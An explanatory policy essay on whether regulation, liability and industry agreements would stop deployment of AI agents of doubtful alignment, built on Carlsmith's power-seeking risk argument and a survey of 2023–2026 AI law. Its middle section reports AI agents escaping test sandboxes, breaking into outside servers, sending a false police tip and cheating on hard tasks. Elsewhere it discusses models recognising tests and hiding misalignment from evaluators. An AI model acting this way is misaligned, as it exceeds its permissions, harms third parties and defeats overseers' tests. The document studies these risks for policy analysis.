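# Would regulation, liability and industry coordination stop the deployment of AI agents whose alignment is in doubt?

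## The argument's deployment step and where brakes enter

An AI agent is a computer system that makes plans and acts on them to pursue a goal, whereas an ordinary chatbot only answers. An agent is aligned if it does what its designers intend. Some researchers fear that a very capable agent with faulty objectives would try to gain power over people, because power helps with almost any objective, and that humanity could permanently lose control of its future as a result. Normally, this could happen only after someone deployed the agent. Governments can forbid deployment, courts can make it expensive, and companies can promise not to deploy or agree with their rivals to wait. A brake is any such rule, cost, promise or agreement that could stop or delay a deployment that a developer would otherwise make. How worried people should be about losing control depends partly on how well these brakes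 work.

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, written for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2021) splits the argument for this risk into six premises about the world by 2070. The percentages are his 2021 estimates of how likely each premise is if the ones before it are true.

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build what he calls APS systems (65%).
2. People have strong incentives to build and deploy them (80%).
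3. It is much harder to build APS systems that would never seek power in unintended ways once in use than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy (40%).
4. Some deployed APS systems do seek power in unintended ways, and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage (65%).
5. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential (95%).

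The product is about 5%. By May 2022 he had raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. He never claimed much precision, and his low and high guesses for the premises gave products from about 1% to about 40%.

### APS systems, practical alignment and deployment

APS stands for advanced, planning and strategically aware. A system has advanced capability, in Carlsmith's sense, if it beats the best humans at some task that confers real power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking or political persuasion. It plans if it uses a model of the world to pick actions that serve its objectives. It is strategically aware if that model is good enough to represent what gaining or keeping power over people would achieve. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at the board game Go, plans but has no strategic awareness, because its model covers only the game. The definition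 doesn't require human-level ability at every task, so a system that specializes in hacking could meet it. One reader whom Open Philanthropy asked to comment on the draft wrote, in the foundation's *Alignment report reviewer questions* form, that developers may have to build systems that can work out how to seize power but choose not to.

Carlsmith calls behaviour misaligned when a system competently pursues the wrong objective. A trading program that misjudges a share price has made a mistake, which doesn't count as misalignment. Not all misalignment threatens the future. In his example, a program running an electricity grid responds to certain storms by supplying only one of the two towns it should serve. People may suffer, but the program doesn't try to stop its engineers from fixing it. His concern is misalignment that leads to power-seeking (PS). A system is fully PS-aligned if no physically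 possible input would lead it to seek power in unintended ways. It is practically PS-aligned if it doesn't do so on any input it actually receives, and practically PS-misaligned if it does so on at least one input it receives in use.

Practical alignment depends on circumstances as well as on the system. The same model might be practically aligned on a computer with no internet connection but misaligned as an assistant with access to a bank account. A regulator can therefore sometimes remove the danger by limiting where a system may run, without banning it or changing its code.

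A system is deployed when it leaves development and testing and gains influence on the real world, even if only through people who follow its advice. A company that keeps a model for its own work has still deployed it once the model's output affects events outside testing. Carlsmith treats deployment as a single moment for simplicity, but he admits that it is often gradual. OpenAI, for instance, let some people try its language model GPT-3 early and then opened a limited service that it still controlled. Carlsmith also allows for what he calls unintentional deployment, in which a system breaks out of its training environment or gains outside influence in some other way without anyone choosing to release it, but he thinks deliberate releases are the larger danger.

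### A premise without a number

Strong incentives and a supply of attractive but misaligned systems do not guarantee that anyone will use those systems. Carlsmith raises this difficulty: if engineers could not build planes that stayed in the air, people would probably stop flying. His fourth premise begins with systems already deployed, so it depends on a further claim, the deployment premise, that people will deploy some practically PS-misaligned systems. He defends this claim over several pages but does not give it a separate probability.

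The deployment step is easy to overlook. Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking*, matched Carlsmith's premises to a set of simpler claims, and restated the fourth as the claim that some capable, misaligned systems will seek power to achieve their goals. That version leaves out deployment. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, calls the step Misaligned Deployment and disputes it. He accepts that future agents will be misaligned to some degree; an agent that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would count. But the argument needs agents so indifferent to human disempowerment that they would accept it to achieve their goals, and he finds no good reason to expect those. He points out that language models understand moral instructions well. When he told GPT-4o to imagine that it was a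 superintelligence with the sole aim of curing cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, it refused for the right reasons.

The refusal is weaker evidence than it looks, since a strategically aware system with bad objectives would also know which answer people hope to hear. In any case, Thorstad's objection is about what engineers will build, and leaves open what anyone would do to stop a release. The reader who filled in Open Philanthropy's form similarly hoped that training could teach systems to rate violent or power-grabbing plans very poorly, even if their other objectives were off. Carlsmith replied that this might work and that it was one of his main sources of optimism. The brakes matter mainly if such training fails for at least some systems and those systems look fine.

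### How a developer decides

Suppose the leaders of a company, laboratory or government project have built an APS system that is in fact practically PS-misaligned. They can deploy it, test it further, retrain it or scrap it. Carlsmith divides the factors in their decision into their beliefs about the system's alignment and the benefits and costs they expect if it is aligned or misaligned. The more likely they think either case is, the more its benefits and costs count.

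The people deciding whether to deploy an AI agent may not know that anything is wrong. Their beliefs depend on how hard they have looked, how good their tools are, how closely the tests resemble real use, and whether they have seen such failures before. An agent whose goals are served by being deployed has a reason to behave well in tests, so good results are less informative than they would be for a bridge or a rocket.

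The incentives to release a system are profit, prestige, power for the firm or its country, the momentum of research, fear of a competitor, and the good the system could do, for example against disease. Some of the benefits arrive even if the system is misaligned, because a system that will seek power later can earn money until then. Carlsmith lists four reasons against release: an unreliable product may not sell; failures bring legal, regulatory, reputational and economic losses; a bad enough failure could hurt the decision-makers and their families; and the decision-makers may care about everyone else.

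Market pressure alone keeps some misaligned systems from being deployed. Nobody knowingly sells a household robot that attacks the cat, and few people would buy a system that visibly ignores instructions. The harder cases are systems that perform very well in testing, because their usefulness is a reason to deploy them despite doubts about their alignment. Carlsmith illustrates this with a thought experiment about genetically engineered chimpanzees that are cleverer than humans. They will design vaccines or win elections in exchange for food and entertainment, but would seize power if they saw a good chance. Scientists start by keeping them locked in a laboratory, but this becomes very hard once a pandemic arrives or a rival army starts asking the chimps for advice. The passages on why people might use systems they know to be misaligned did more than anything else in the draft to change the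 mind of the reader who answered Open Philanthropy's form.

### The decision as an inequality

Much of this fits on one line. Let B be what the decision-maker gains by releasing now instead of waiting, p the probability they give to a harmful failure, and L the loss that would fall on them if it happened. With probability 1 − p they gain B, and with probability p they end up with B − L. On average that comes to B − p × L, so they release if

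B > p × L

The line leaves out a good deal, including that failures vary in size and that people in a hurry do not compute expected values. But it is enough to show where a brake could act.

Suppose a hypothetical firm stands to gain $5 billion from releasing now, puts the probability of a harmful failure (p) at 5%, and would lose $20 billion (L) if one occurred. That loss is roughly the direct cost to Boeing of the 737 MAX crashes, according to Carlsmith. The expected loss is $1 billion, a fifth of the gain, so the firm releases. Stopping it would take an L above $100 billion at the same p, or a p above 25% at the same L. Smaller increases in both can also be enough. If p is 10%, for example, any L above $50 billion would stop the release.

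L covers only what the decision-maker loses. A failure at the threshold of the fourth premise would do $1 trillion of damage, so a 5% chance of one is an expected loss to society of $50 billion. That is ten times what the firm gains, but the firm weighs only its own expected loss of $1 billion. Carlsmith compares this gap to carbon emissions, where emitters bear little of the harm.

The probability p is the firm's estimate, and it may be badly wrong. In the case under discussion the system really is misaligned, but weak tests or deception by the system may have persuaded the firm that the chance of failure is one in a thousand. L would then have to exceed $5 trillion to stop the firm from deploying. Threats of later punishment therefore do little to deter a firm that sincerely believes the risk is low.

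### What each brake changes

A ban removes the option to release. If the firm obeys, the sizes of B, p and L no longer matter, which is the main attraction of a ban. If the firm is tempted to disobey, it weighs the penalty, discounted by the chance of escaping notice, along with B, p and L.

Liability, the duty to pay for harm one has caused, raises L. In principle, a court could raise L to the full amount of the damage, though no firm can pay more than it owns. A damaged reputation also raises L if customers leave after an accident, even without a court ruling.

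Required testing can raise or lower p. If an evaluator catches the invented firm's system deceiving its overseers and the firm's estimate rises to 30%, the expected loss becomes $6 billion and the firm holds back. If the system passes every test and the estimate drops to 1%, the expected loss is only $200 million and the case for release gets stronger. If the system passed because it recognised the test, the testing rule has made things worse. How well a duty to test restrains deployment therefore depends on how accurate the tests are, unless the law also forbids release when results are doubtful.

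An agreement among rivals reduces what a firm loses by waiting, which is often most of B. Suppose $4.5 billion of the firm's $5 billion comes from customers who would otherwise go to whichever competitor released first. If all the competitors hold back and the firm trusts them to, B falls to $0.5 billion. That is less than the expected loss of $1 billion, so the firm waits, even though nobody has made the system safer or the penalty heavier. Competition has the opposite effect. Carlsmith describes a loop in which one developer accepts more risk to get ahead, the others accept more to keep up, and each round adds to the pressure on the first.

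None of this applies to unintentional deployment, because there is no release decision to influence. Only rules about how developers train and contain their systems could affect it.

### Has something already raised the bottom?

Carlsmith concedes that firms in many industries, including pharmaceuticals, race to be first without a collapse in safety. He suggests that market forces, regulation and legal liability may have raised the "bottom" of the race high enough to keep products acceptably safe. He thinks AI could go either way. Which pressures will apply to a given kind of AI is an empirical question that abstract models of races cannot settle. But he leans towards pessimism, because countries have coordinated poorly on climate change and the greatest harm from an AI catastrophe would fall on future generations, whose losses firms barely take into account.

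Aschenbrenner (2021), in *Alignment report reviewer questions*, argued instead that societies are, if anything, far too cautious about new technology. He cited nuclear energy and the suspension of a Covid vaccine over very rare side effects, and he expected people to take extraordinary steps to shut down AI systems that began to go wrong. Carlsmith granted that this record of caution was worth keeping in mind, but pointed to gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous, as a case where caution failed. Aschenbrenner's confidence is also mostly about what people do once a system has started to misbehave, whereas the deployment premise concerns the earlier decision to deploy it, when it may have done nothing alarming.

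Carlsmith's estimates already account for the brakes in two premises. He gives the third premise only 40%, partly because regulation, liability and public backlash make a doubtful system less attractive to deploy. He gives the fourth 65%, and not more, partly because developers have strong reasons, including regulation, to avoid trillion-dollar mistakes. A reader who thinks the brakes are stronger than he assumed can lower those two numbers, but also discounting the final 5% would count the same brakes twice.

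Revising them sensibly takes facts about particular brakes, and five questions bring out most of what matters.

- What triggers it? A rule might apply once a model shows a certain level of skill at hacking, or only after an accident. The deployment premise calls for something else, a brake that responds to alignment doubt: unresolved evidence or uncertainty about whether the system will act as intended.
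- Who decides that the trigger has occurred? A developer knows its system best and also stands to collect B. An outside inspector has no such stake, but may see only what the developer shows.
- What can it stop? Some brakes block a public launch and leave the company free to use the model internally. Others only send a bill afterwards.
- Whom does it reach? Holding back the most careful developer achieves little if a careless one, perhaps in another country, can release something similar.
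- Does it last? Legislatures repeal laws and companies rewrite promises. The temptation also grows as systems become more useful, and every uneventful month of good behaviour, genuine or not, pushes p down.

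## Political will to bind AI developers, 2023 to 2026

Only a government can forbid a company to release an AI system, and it will do so only if enough people in office want it to. A legislature has to pass the law, a president or governor has to sign it, an agency has to enforce it, and the winners of the next election have to keep it. Political will is the readiness of those people to act when doing so means giving something up, such as campaign money or a lead over a foreign rival. Politicians voice alarm about AI far more often than they vote on it, so the best evidence of political will is what they signed, vetoed and repealed. Much of what governments announced between 2023 and 2026 was not binding, meaning that a developer who ignored it would face no penalty.

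### First rules, 2023 and 2024

Within a year of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, heads of government were addressing AI safety. On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order, an instruction to federal agencies that needs no vote in Congress and that the next president can cancel in a day. The order required developers to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and to share the results of their safety tests, but it gave no agency the power to stop a release.

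Two days later Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could do catastrophic harm, with loss of control among the possible causes. The declaration was not binding, though Britain and the United States each set up an institute to test models.

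The EU went furthest in binding AI developers. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy, worried about their young AI companies, pressed for self-regulation of general-purpose models and nearly succeeded. Parliament passed the Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, and it entered into force that August. The Commission's power to enforce the duties on developers of general-purpose models began only on 2 August 2026, more than five years after the proposal.

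California came close to a stricter rule in August 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047, a bill covering models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to be able to shut such a model down, and barred them from releasing one that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable damage. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He argued that a rule based on a model's size and cost could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to basic functions whether or not a system was used in a risky setting, and he wanted rules based on better evidence of what AI systems could do. He agreed with the bill's sponsor that the state should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

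These are respectable objections, and regulators still argue about the one about size. But OpenAI, Google, Meta and several California Democrats in Congress had also lobbied against the bill, and outsiders cannot tell how much each consideration influenced the governor.

### The reversal of 2025 and the fight over state law

President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office, 20 January 2025, ending a duty to report that had lasted less than fifteen months. Three weeks later, governments met in Paris for a successor to the Bletchley summit. The French hosts had renamed the event the AI Action Summit and used it to announce about €109 billion of investment. Vice President JD Vance told delegates he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety. The United States and Britain declined to sign the mild, non-binding closing declaration.

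With no federal rule in place, the debate moved to the states, and to whether the federal government should stop them from making their own rules. Under the US constitution, a federal statute overrides a conflicting state law, which is called pre-emption. AI companies favoured pre-emption because they did not want to follow fifty sets of rules. Its effect on the checks on developers depends on the federal law that replaces the state ones. A strict national standard would cover every developer in the country, while a national law without safety duties would remove the only binding American rules.

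In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Opposition was weaker than that margin suggests, because a compromise had collapsed the night before and even the ban's main sponsor, Ted Cruz, voted to remove it. Still, its supporters could not assemble a majority, and an attempt to attach a similar clause to the annual defence bill failed in December.

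Trump then tried to curb state AI laws without Congress, signing an executive order on 11 December 2025. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so this one worked indirectly. He told the Justice Department to form a team to sue states over their AI laws. He told the Commerce Department to list the laws it found too burdensome and to withhold some broadband money from the states that had them. Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach* described the order as a challenge to voters in both Republican and Democratic states, from South Dakota to California, and predicted that candidates would campaign on it.

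States passed laws regardless. In California, Newsom had already signed SB 53, the same state senator's successor to the vetoed bill, in September 2025. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that the bill had lost safety and liability provisions after industry lobbying. New York's governor signed a similar law later in December, in defiance of Trump's order. Both laws rely far more on disclosure than on prohibition, which helps explain how they survived.

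Public opinion does not explain these swings. The Pew Research Center has repeatedly asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. The share who said yes rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023, and was still 50% in 2025. Between the 2023 and 2025 surveys, the federal government adopted its main rule on frontier models and then scrapped it. Politicians evidently have a good deal of freedom on an issue that worries the public, as long as few people base their votes on it.

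### Washington takes notice, April to June 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would release its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations, though no law required this limit. It said the model was too good at hacking for a general release, and that the selected organisations could use it to secure their software.

Soon afterwards, on 2 June, Trump signed an order asking developers to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release. Cameron (2026), in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, called this a drastic change of position. The order's timing and its focus on the models most capable of cyberattacks suggest that Mythos influenced it. Companies could decline the request, however, and the government gained no authority to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates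 Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026). The administration wanted to examine frontier models but was still unwilling to bind their developers. It was also much more concerned about people misusing the models than about whether the models would follow instructions.

### The summer incidents

That second worry became public on 21 July 2026, when OpenAI announced that one of its AI systems had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The system was supposed to be in an isolated test environment. Other announcements followed for almost three months. The table takes its dates from the Associated Press chronology *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026).

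| What happened | When | Made public | By whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| An OpenAI system entered Hugging Face's servers | July | 21 July | OpenAI, about a week after Hugging Face noticed an intrusion |
| Anthropic models entered three organisations | Earlier tests | 30 July | Anthropic, after reviewing more than 141,000 test runs |
| A Meta model entered another company | An earlier test | 5 August | Meta |
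| Google's Gemini entered three companies | May | 18 September | Google, after the *Wall Street Journal* asked |
| An OpenAI agent entered an Australian health statistics portal | 18 June | 24 September | Australia's prime minister |
| Agents of uncertain origin tried and failed to enter a Canadian government website | 28 May and 9 June | 28 September | Transluce, a research group that evaluates AI |
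| An Anthropic model sent a false tip about a murder to a Philadelphia police website | 18 July | 9 October | Anthropic |

The damage was small. The Australian portal held only aggregate figures, the Philadelphia site marked the tip as spam, and Canada found no sign that anyone had got in. The delays are more troubling. Australians learned of the June intrusion fourteen weeks after it happened, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal it. Google's three break-ins came out after about four months, and only because a newspaper asked. Legislators cannot act on incidents they have not heard about, and in 2026 the people who knew first usually had the most to lose from a strict response.

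In September, OpenAI and Anthropic both said the incidents had gone further than they first disclosed, ITPro reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*. They put much of the blame on small operational mistakes and on tasks that were impossible or so hard that the agents resorted to cheating.

People disagreed about what sort of warning this was. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that commentators were lumping different failures together. OpenAI's agents had found a way out of their test environment. Anthropic and Meta had connected theirs to the internet by accident. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that published its own incident report on 4 August, had connected its agents deliberately. Martin thought the common failure was that nobody was monitoring the agents.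 If he is right, the remedy is better laboratory security, and the incidents provide little evidence about the systems' goals.

That reading explains how the agents got out but not why they then broke into other people's computers. Nobody at these companies had told the models to attack real organisations, and OpenAI said of the Australian case that its models "took actions we did not intend". In Carlsmith's terms that is misaligned behaviour, though of a modest kind. The agents seem to have been looking for a solution to a test, and there is no sign that any of them was trying to gain lasting power. None of the break-ins followed a decision to release a product. They come closest to what Carlsmith called unintentional deployment, and a rule that applied only at public release would not have covered any of them.

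### September 2026

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that by 10 August members of Congress from both parties and law enforcement officials in many states were calling for regulation. In early September, Senator Bernie Sanders went further than any of them and proposed to force a pause and make the most advanced AI illegal. Such a ban would bind even a firm that believed its model was safe, but it had very little chance of passing in a Republican-controlled Congress.

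On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, publicly resigned. He wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly and that both were gambling with people's lives in a race to build self-improving systems. Researchers had resigned over AI safety before, but this time a senior colleague who was staying agreed with much of what the departing researcher wrote. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning a system far smarter than people. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) reports these statements alongside Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's remark the same day that the United States could not pause because China would not, and that nothing else would matter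 if China pulled ahead.

On 12 September the heads of the leading American laboratories endorsed a slower pace of development. Within days legislators were begging the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, to keep the chamber in session and act on AI, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. David Sacks, a former Trump official, suspected a ploy to win favourable regulation or sway the election, and dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. Trump called the talk of a slowdown a "conspiracy".

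Newsom acted first, ordering two state agencies on 18 September to recommend changes to California's law by 16 November. The changes were to include outside safety evaluators at AI companies, wider reporting of incidents in which people lose control of a system, and a way to shut models down in an emergency. Some of these proposals came from a bill Newsom had vetoed two years earlier (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). The order placed no new duty on any developer. The AI laws he signed at the end of the month (Governor of California, 2026, *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger*) were mainly about protecting workers.

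On 29 September Trump signed an order making "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*), and technology companies signed a separate accord. At the event, Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies rather than regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). A day earlier, OpenAI had withdrawn its GPT-6.1 Astra model from its October schedule after poor results in alignment tests. No American authority could have ordered the withdrawal. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gave OpenAI credit for the decision but found it alarming that the decision was the company's to make.

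Enforcement officials did use their existing powers. In October the US Federal Trade Commission confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, and the European Commission sent both companies requests for information.

### What the midterms changed

On 3 November 2026 the Democrats won both houses of Congress. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a law firm's advice to its clients, counted at least 256 of the 435 House seats and 55 of the 100 Senate seats for them. The new members take office in January 2027.

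It is less clear whether the voters wanted safety rules. Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, cites an NBC exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. That question combines AI with data centres, and the data centre issue is about electricity bills and land. Local ballots also showed opposition to data centres, with 40 of 41 measures going against the industry. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, judged that AI had decided few votes outside such local contests. Candidates also campaigned on lost jobs and on children's use of chatbots. Someone who voted against a data centre may not care whether an AI agent obeys its designers.

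The industry's money mattered less than some had feared. In September, *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?* (Janssen, 2026) had contrasted the calls for action with heavy spending by rival political committees tied to the technology industry. By Gage's figures, committees that favoured light regulation spent $27.9 million, while those that favoured safety rules or opposed the industry on populist grounds spent $44.4 million. Hashim reports that Leading the Future, the best-known committee on the industry's side, lost the only competitive race it entered. One race is thin evidence, but Hashim expects members of Congress to fear the industry's money less than they did.

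Hashim expects Congress to pass a bill in the first few months of 2027 that is stronger than the FRONTIER Act, the existing proposal by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. The bill he expects would set tough safety standards, make testing mandatory, require government approval for the most powerful models and pre-empt less state law than the FRONTIER Act. If it became law, a federal agency could, for the first time, refuse to allow a model's release.

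Despite the size of their victory, the Democrats can't pass most bills alone. Overcoming a Senate filibuster takes 60 votes, so with 55 or 56 seats they need four or five Republicans. If Trump vetoed a bill, an override would take two-thirds of each house, which means 67 senators, eleven or twelve of them Republicans, and 290 members of the House, where the Democrats would be roughly 30 short. Hashim thinks Trump might sign, because he hates losing and the companies are toning down their opposition. Trump may, but he revoked the last federal rule on his first day and spent September dismissing the idea of a slowdown.

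The majority may also split. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026), in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, observe that the Democrats who won are very different from one another, agree little about AI, and need policies that voters will notice in their daily lives by 2028. That favours action on electricity bills, jobs and children. Voters see no effect from a rule that keeps a misaligned system off the market, and if the rule works, opponents can say the danger was never real.

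WilmerHale makes the more modest and safer prediction that there will be hearings, document requests and subpoenas. These would examine how companies test models before release and whether the government's testing body, which the administration has renamed twice, still has enough staff and independence. None of these steps needs the president's signature. An inquiry cannot forbid a release, but it can reveal facts that a developer would have kept private.

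Rijo (2026), in *Democrats win Congress*, concluded that the election had upended Republican plans to override state AI laws. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive, possibly alongside a federal standard. California is preparing to add to its own AI laws. On 18 November, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) presented recommendations that Newsom had ordered in September. They would let the state set baseline standards, order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, and cap the use of AI to design its own successors. The legislature has not yet voted on these proposals.

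### Do warning shots bring regulation?

Carlsmith foresaw something like the summer of 2026. He reasoned that if alignment is a real problem, weaker systems will probably misbehave first, in ways that people notice and can correct. He called such cases warning shots, and his examples included agents that break out of contained environments and get unauthorised access to resources. He thought warning shots should worry everyone a great deal, but doubted they would be enough.

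One of his reasons is that recognising a problem does not solve it, and some apparent solutions only hide it. Penalising a model for lying may teach it to avoid only the lies that people can detect. He also expected warning signs to become rarer as systems improved, whether or not they became safer, because a more intelligent agent is better at predicting what its overseers will catch. People might then conclude that early systems misbehaved because they were less intelligent, and that progress had fixed the problem. Even if everyone accepted that current methods were inadequate, some developers would continue, because they thought the risk was lower than others did or were willing to take it for profit or power.

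An early warning leaves years for research and legislation, while one that comes just before very capable systems leaves almost none. Carlsmith drew a comparison with climate change, which was still getting worse when he wrote even though scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and governments began to pay it serious attention in the late 1960s. He acknowledged that an AI failure could be more sudden and much easier to trace to its cause, which should make it easier to act on.

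The researcher Ben Garfinkel took the opposite view in 2020. In remarks quoted by Carlsmith, he argued that if progress is gradual, people should notice the problem well before it becomes catastrophic, and presumably would not continue with systems that kept failing in alarming ways. Aschenbrenner is confident that societies overreact to new technology, which supports the same conclusion. Regulation also often follows visible harm, and many drug and aviation rules exist because people died.

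Events since July 2026 give optimists about political will some real support. The strongest example is Governor Newsom of California, who vetoed an emergency shutdown requirement in 2024 and asked for better evidence, then asked his agencies in 2026 to revive the idea once he had that evidence. A federal licence for powerful models was barely discussable in 2025, but by November 2026 a serious analyst expected one within months, a shift that took decades in climate policy.

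The political response to the incidents had still not produced a rule. Newsom's order came 59 days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, the White House accord after 70 days and California's recommendations after 120, but none of them put a legal duty on a developer. On 1 December, more than four months after the disclosure, Trahan (2026), in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, was still urging her party not to wait until 2028 to deliver the protections that, in her view, voters had backed. Two California laws, signed by the autumn, came closest. They set up a system of independent organisations to assess AI models and a register of AI auditors. Legislators had introduced both in 2025, so the incidents can at most have helped them pass, and neither gave the state the emergency power proposed in the November recommendations.

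The Commission's enforcement powers began twelve days after OpenAI's announcement, but the timing was a coincidence, so Europe is not another exception. Those powers came from the political will of 2021 to 2024, and they were ready when the incidents happened only because legislators had acted years earlier. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that formal investigations might open in December or slip to January.

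On 3 September, 44 days after its first disclosure, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. According to Jackson, Britain's AI Security Institute reported later that month that the model carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations at a higher rate than OpenAI's earlier models. The release fits well with Carlsmith's prediction that developers would press on despite clear warnings, although OpenAI also paused some training and held back the next version. So far, the evidence does not fit his prediction that warnings would become rarer, since more capable models were producing more of them. But the institute noted that the model often seemed to know it was in a simulation. If its successors behave better in such tests, observers will have to work out whether their behaviour has improved in general or only when they recognise a test.

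After the Philadelphia incident, Anthropic said it was changing its training to make further misbehaviour less likely. This may fix the problem or only hide it, as Carlsmith worried some fixes would, and nobody outside the company can easily tell which.

How much the delay matters depends on how fast the danger grows. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in September that rogue agents might be able to take over the internet in as little as six months, which would be March 2027. He may well be wrong, and his company sells the technology he is warning about. If Hashim's forecast is right, Congress might pass its law at about the same time, and laws of this kind rarely take effect on the day they are signed. The EU's law took two years to become enforceable against the largest developers. Anything American companies release before a new law takes effect will be governed by rules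 that legislators wrote before the incidents.

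## What triggers a safety rule

Each rule in force in the summer of 2026 had a trigger, the fact or finding that brings it into effect. Most laws and company policies use either the amount of computation used to train a model or some measure of what the model can do. A few also refer to whether the model behaves as its designers intend. The deployment premise is about this last question, which existing rules handle worst.

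### Computation

Training a language model means adjusting billions of numbers through a vast amount of arithmetic. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations poses a systemic risk, which roughly means a risk of large-scale harm across the EU. California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times as many, and applies its heavier duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

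Developers count the operations used in training themselves, and can do most of the counting before training starts. A common rule of thumb is to multiply the number of parameters by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data, and then by six. A hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data would need about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the European threshold. Another five trillion tokens would raise the total to 1.2 × 10²⁵, above the threshold. The developer would then have two weeks to notify the European Commission, and would have to test the model, assess and reduce its risks, and report serious incidents. In California, developers of models above the state's threshold must publish information about a new model when they release it and report serious incidents to the state. Large developers must also publish a safety framework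 and follow it. Neither law forbids releasing a model just because it has crossed the threshold.

The amount of computation used to train a model is a rough proxy for its capability, as Newsom complained when he vetoed SB 1047. It does not indicate whether the model is aligned. If a developer trained the same model twice, once with well-designed rewards and once with rewards that taught it to cheat, both runs would use the same amount of computation.

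### Capability

Company frameworks mostly rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of measured ability that trigger extra safeguards or a halt. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and the ability to speed up AI research. A model that reaches the "High" level in one of these areas needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. The company's own staff run most of the tests, sometimes with outside experts. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that developers typically plan such tests during training and both before and after deployment.

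OpenAI's Astra model shows how a capability threshold works in practice. On 7 August 2026 the company decided that Astra might be Critical for hacking. By 1 September it had concluded, in *Path to Astra*, that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. The designation required stronger safeguards, and Astra went on sale two days later. The threshold is meant to allow this, because it sets conditions for a release and does not rule one out.

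Rule-makers like these two kinds of trigger because they can publish a number or a list of tests years ahead. A developer can tell when it is getting close, and its rivals face the same threshold. A judge can later check whether a model crossed the threshold without determining the model's goals. Alignment is harder to use as a trigger because it has no agreed unit, and nobody can test a system in advance on every input it will receive in use.

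Capability is also a reasonable first filter, because a system too weak to do much damage can be deployed safely whatever its goals. But the filter becomes less useful as models improve, because eventually every new frontier model will exceed the threshold.

A capability threshold becomes harder to apply as models approach it. Anthropic's policy used to require a written case about misalignment once a model could automate a certain amount of AI research. In February, Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached that point, but admitted that it was getting difficult to be confident and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. It published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway. Anthropic rewrote the whole policy later that month and reworded the research threshold in April and again in July, when it conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult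 to operationalize". These repeated changes remove some of the advantage of fixing a trigger in advance.

Safeguards that depend on an estimate of a model's capability can also go unused if the estimate is too low. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face. According to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do.

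### Capable, safeguarded and still doubtful

Many of the safeguards that a capability threshold triggers are meant to prevent people from misusing the model. A filter that blocks requests for malware doesn't stop an agent from breaking into a server on its own initiative, and protecting a model's files from theft doesn't limit what the model does with the access its owner gives it.

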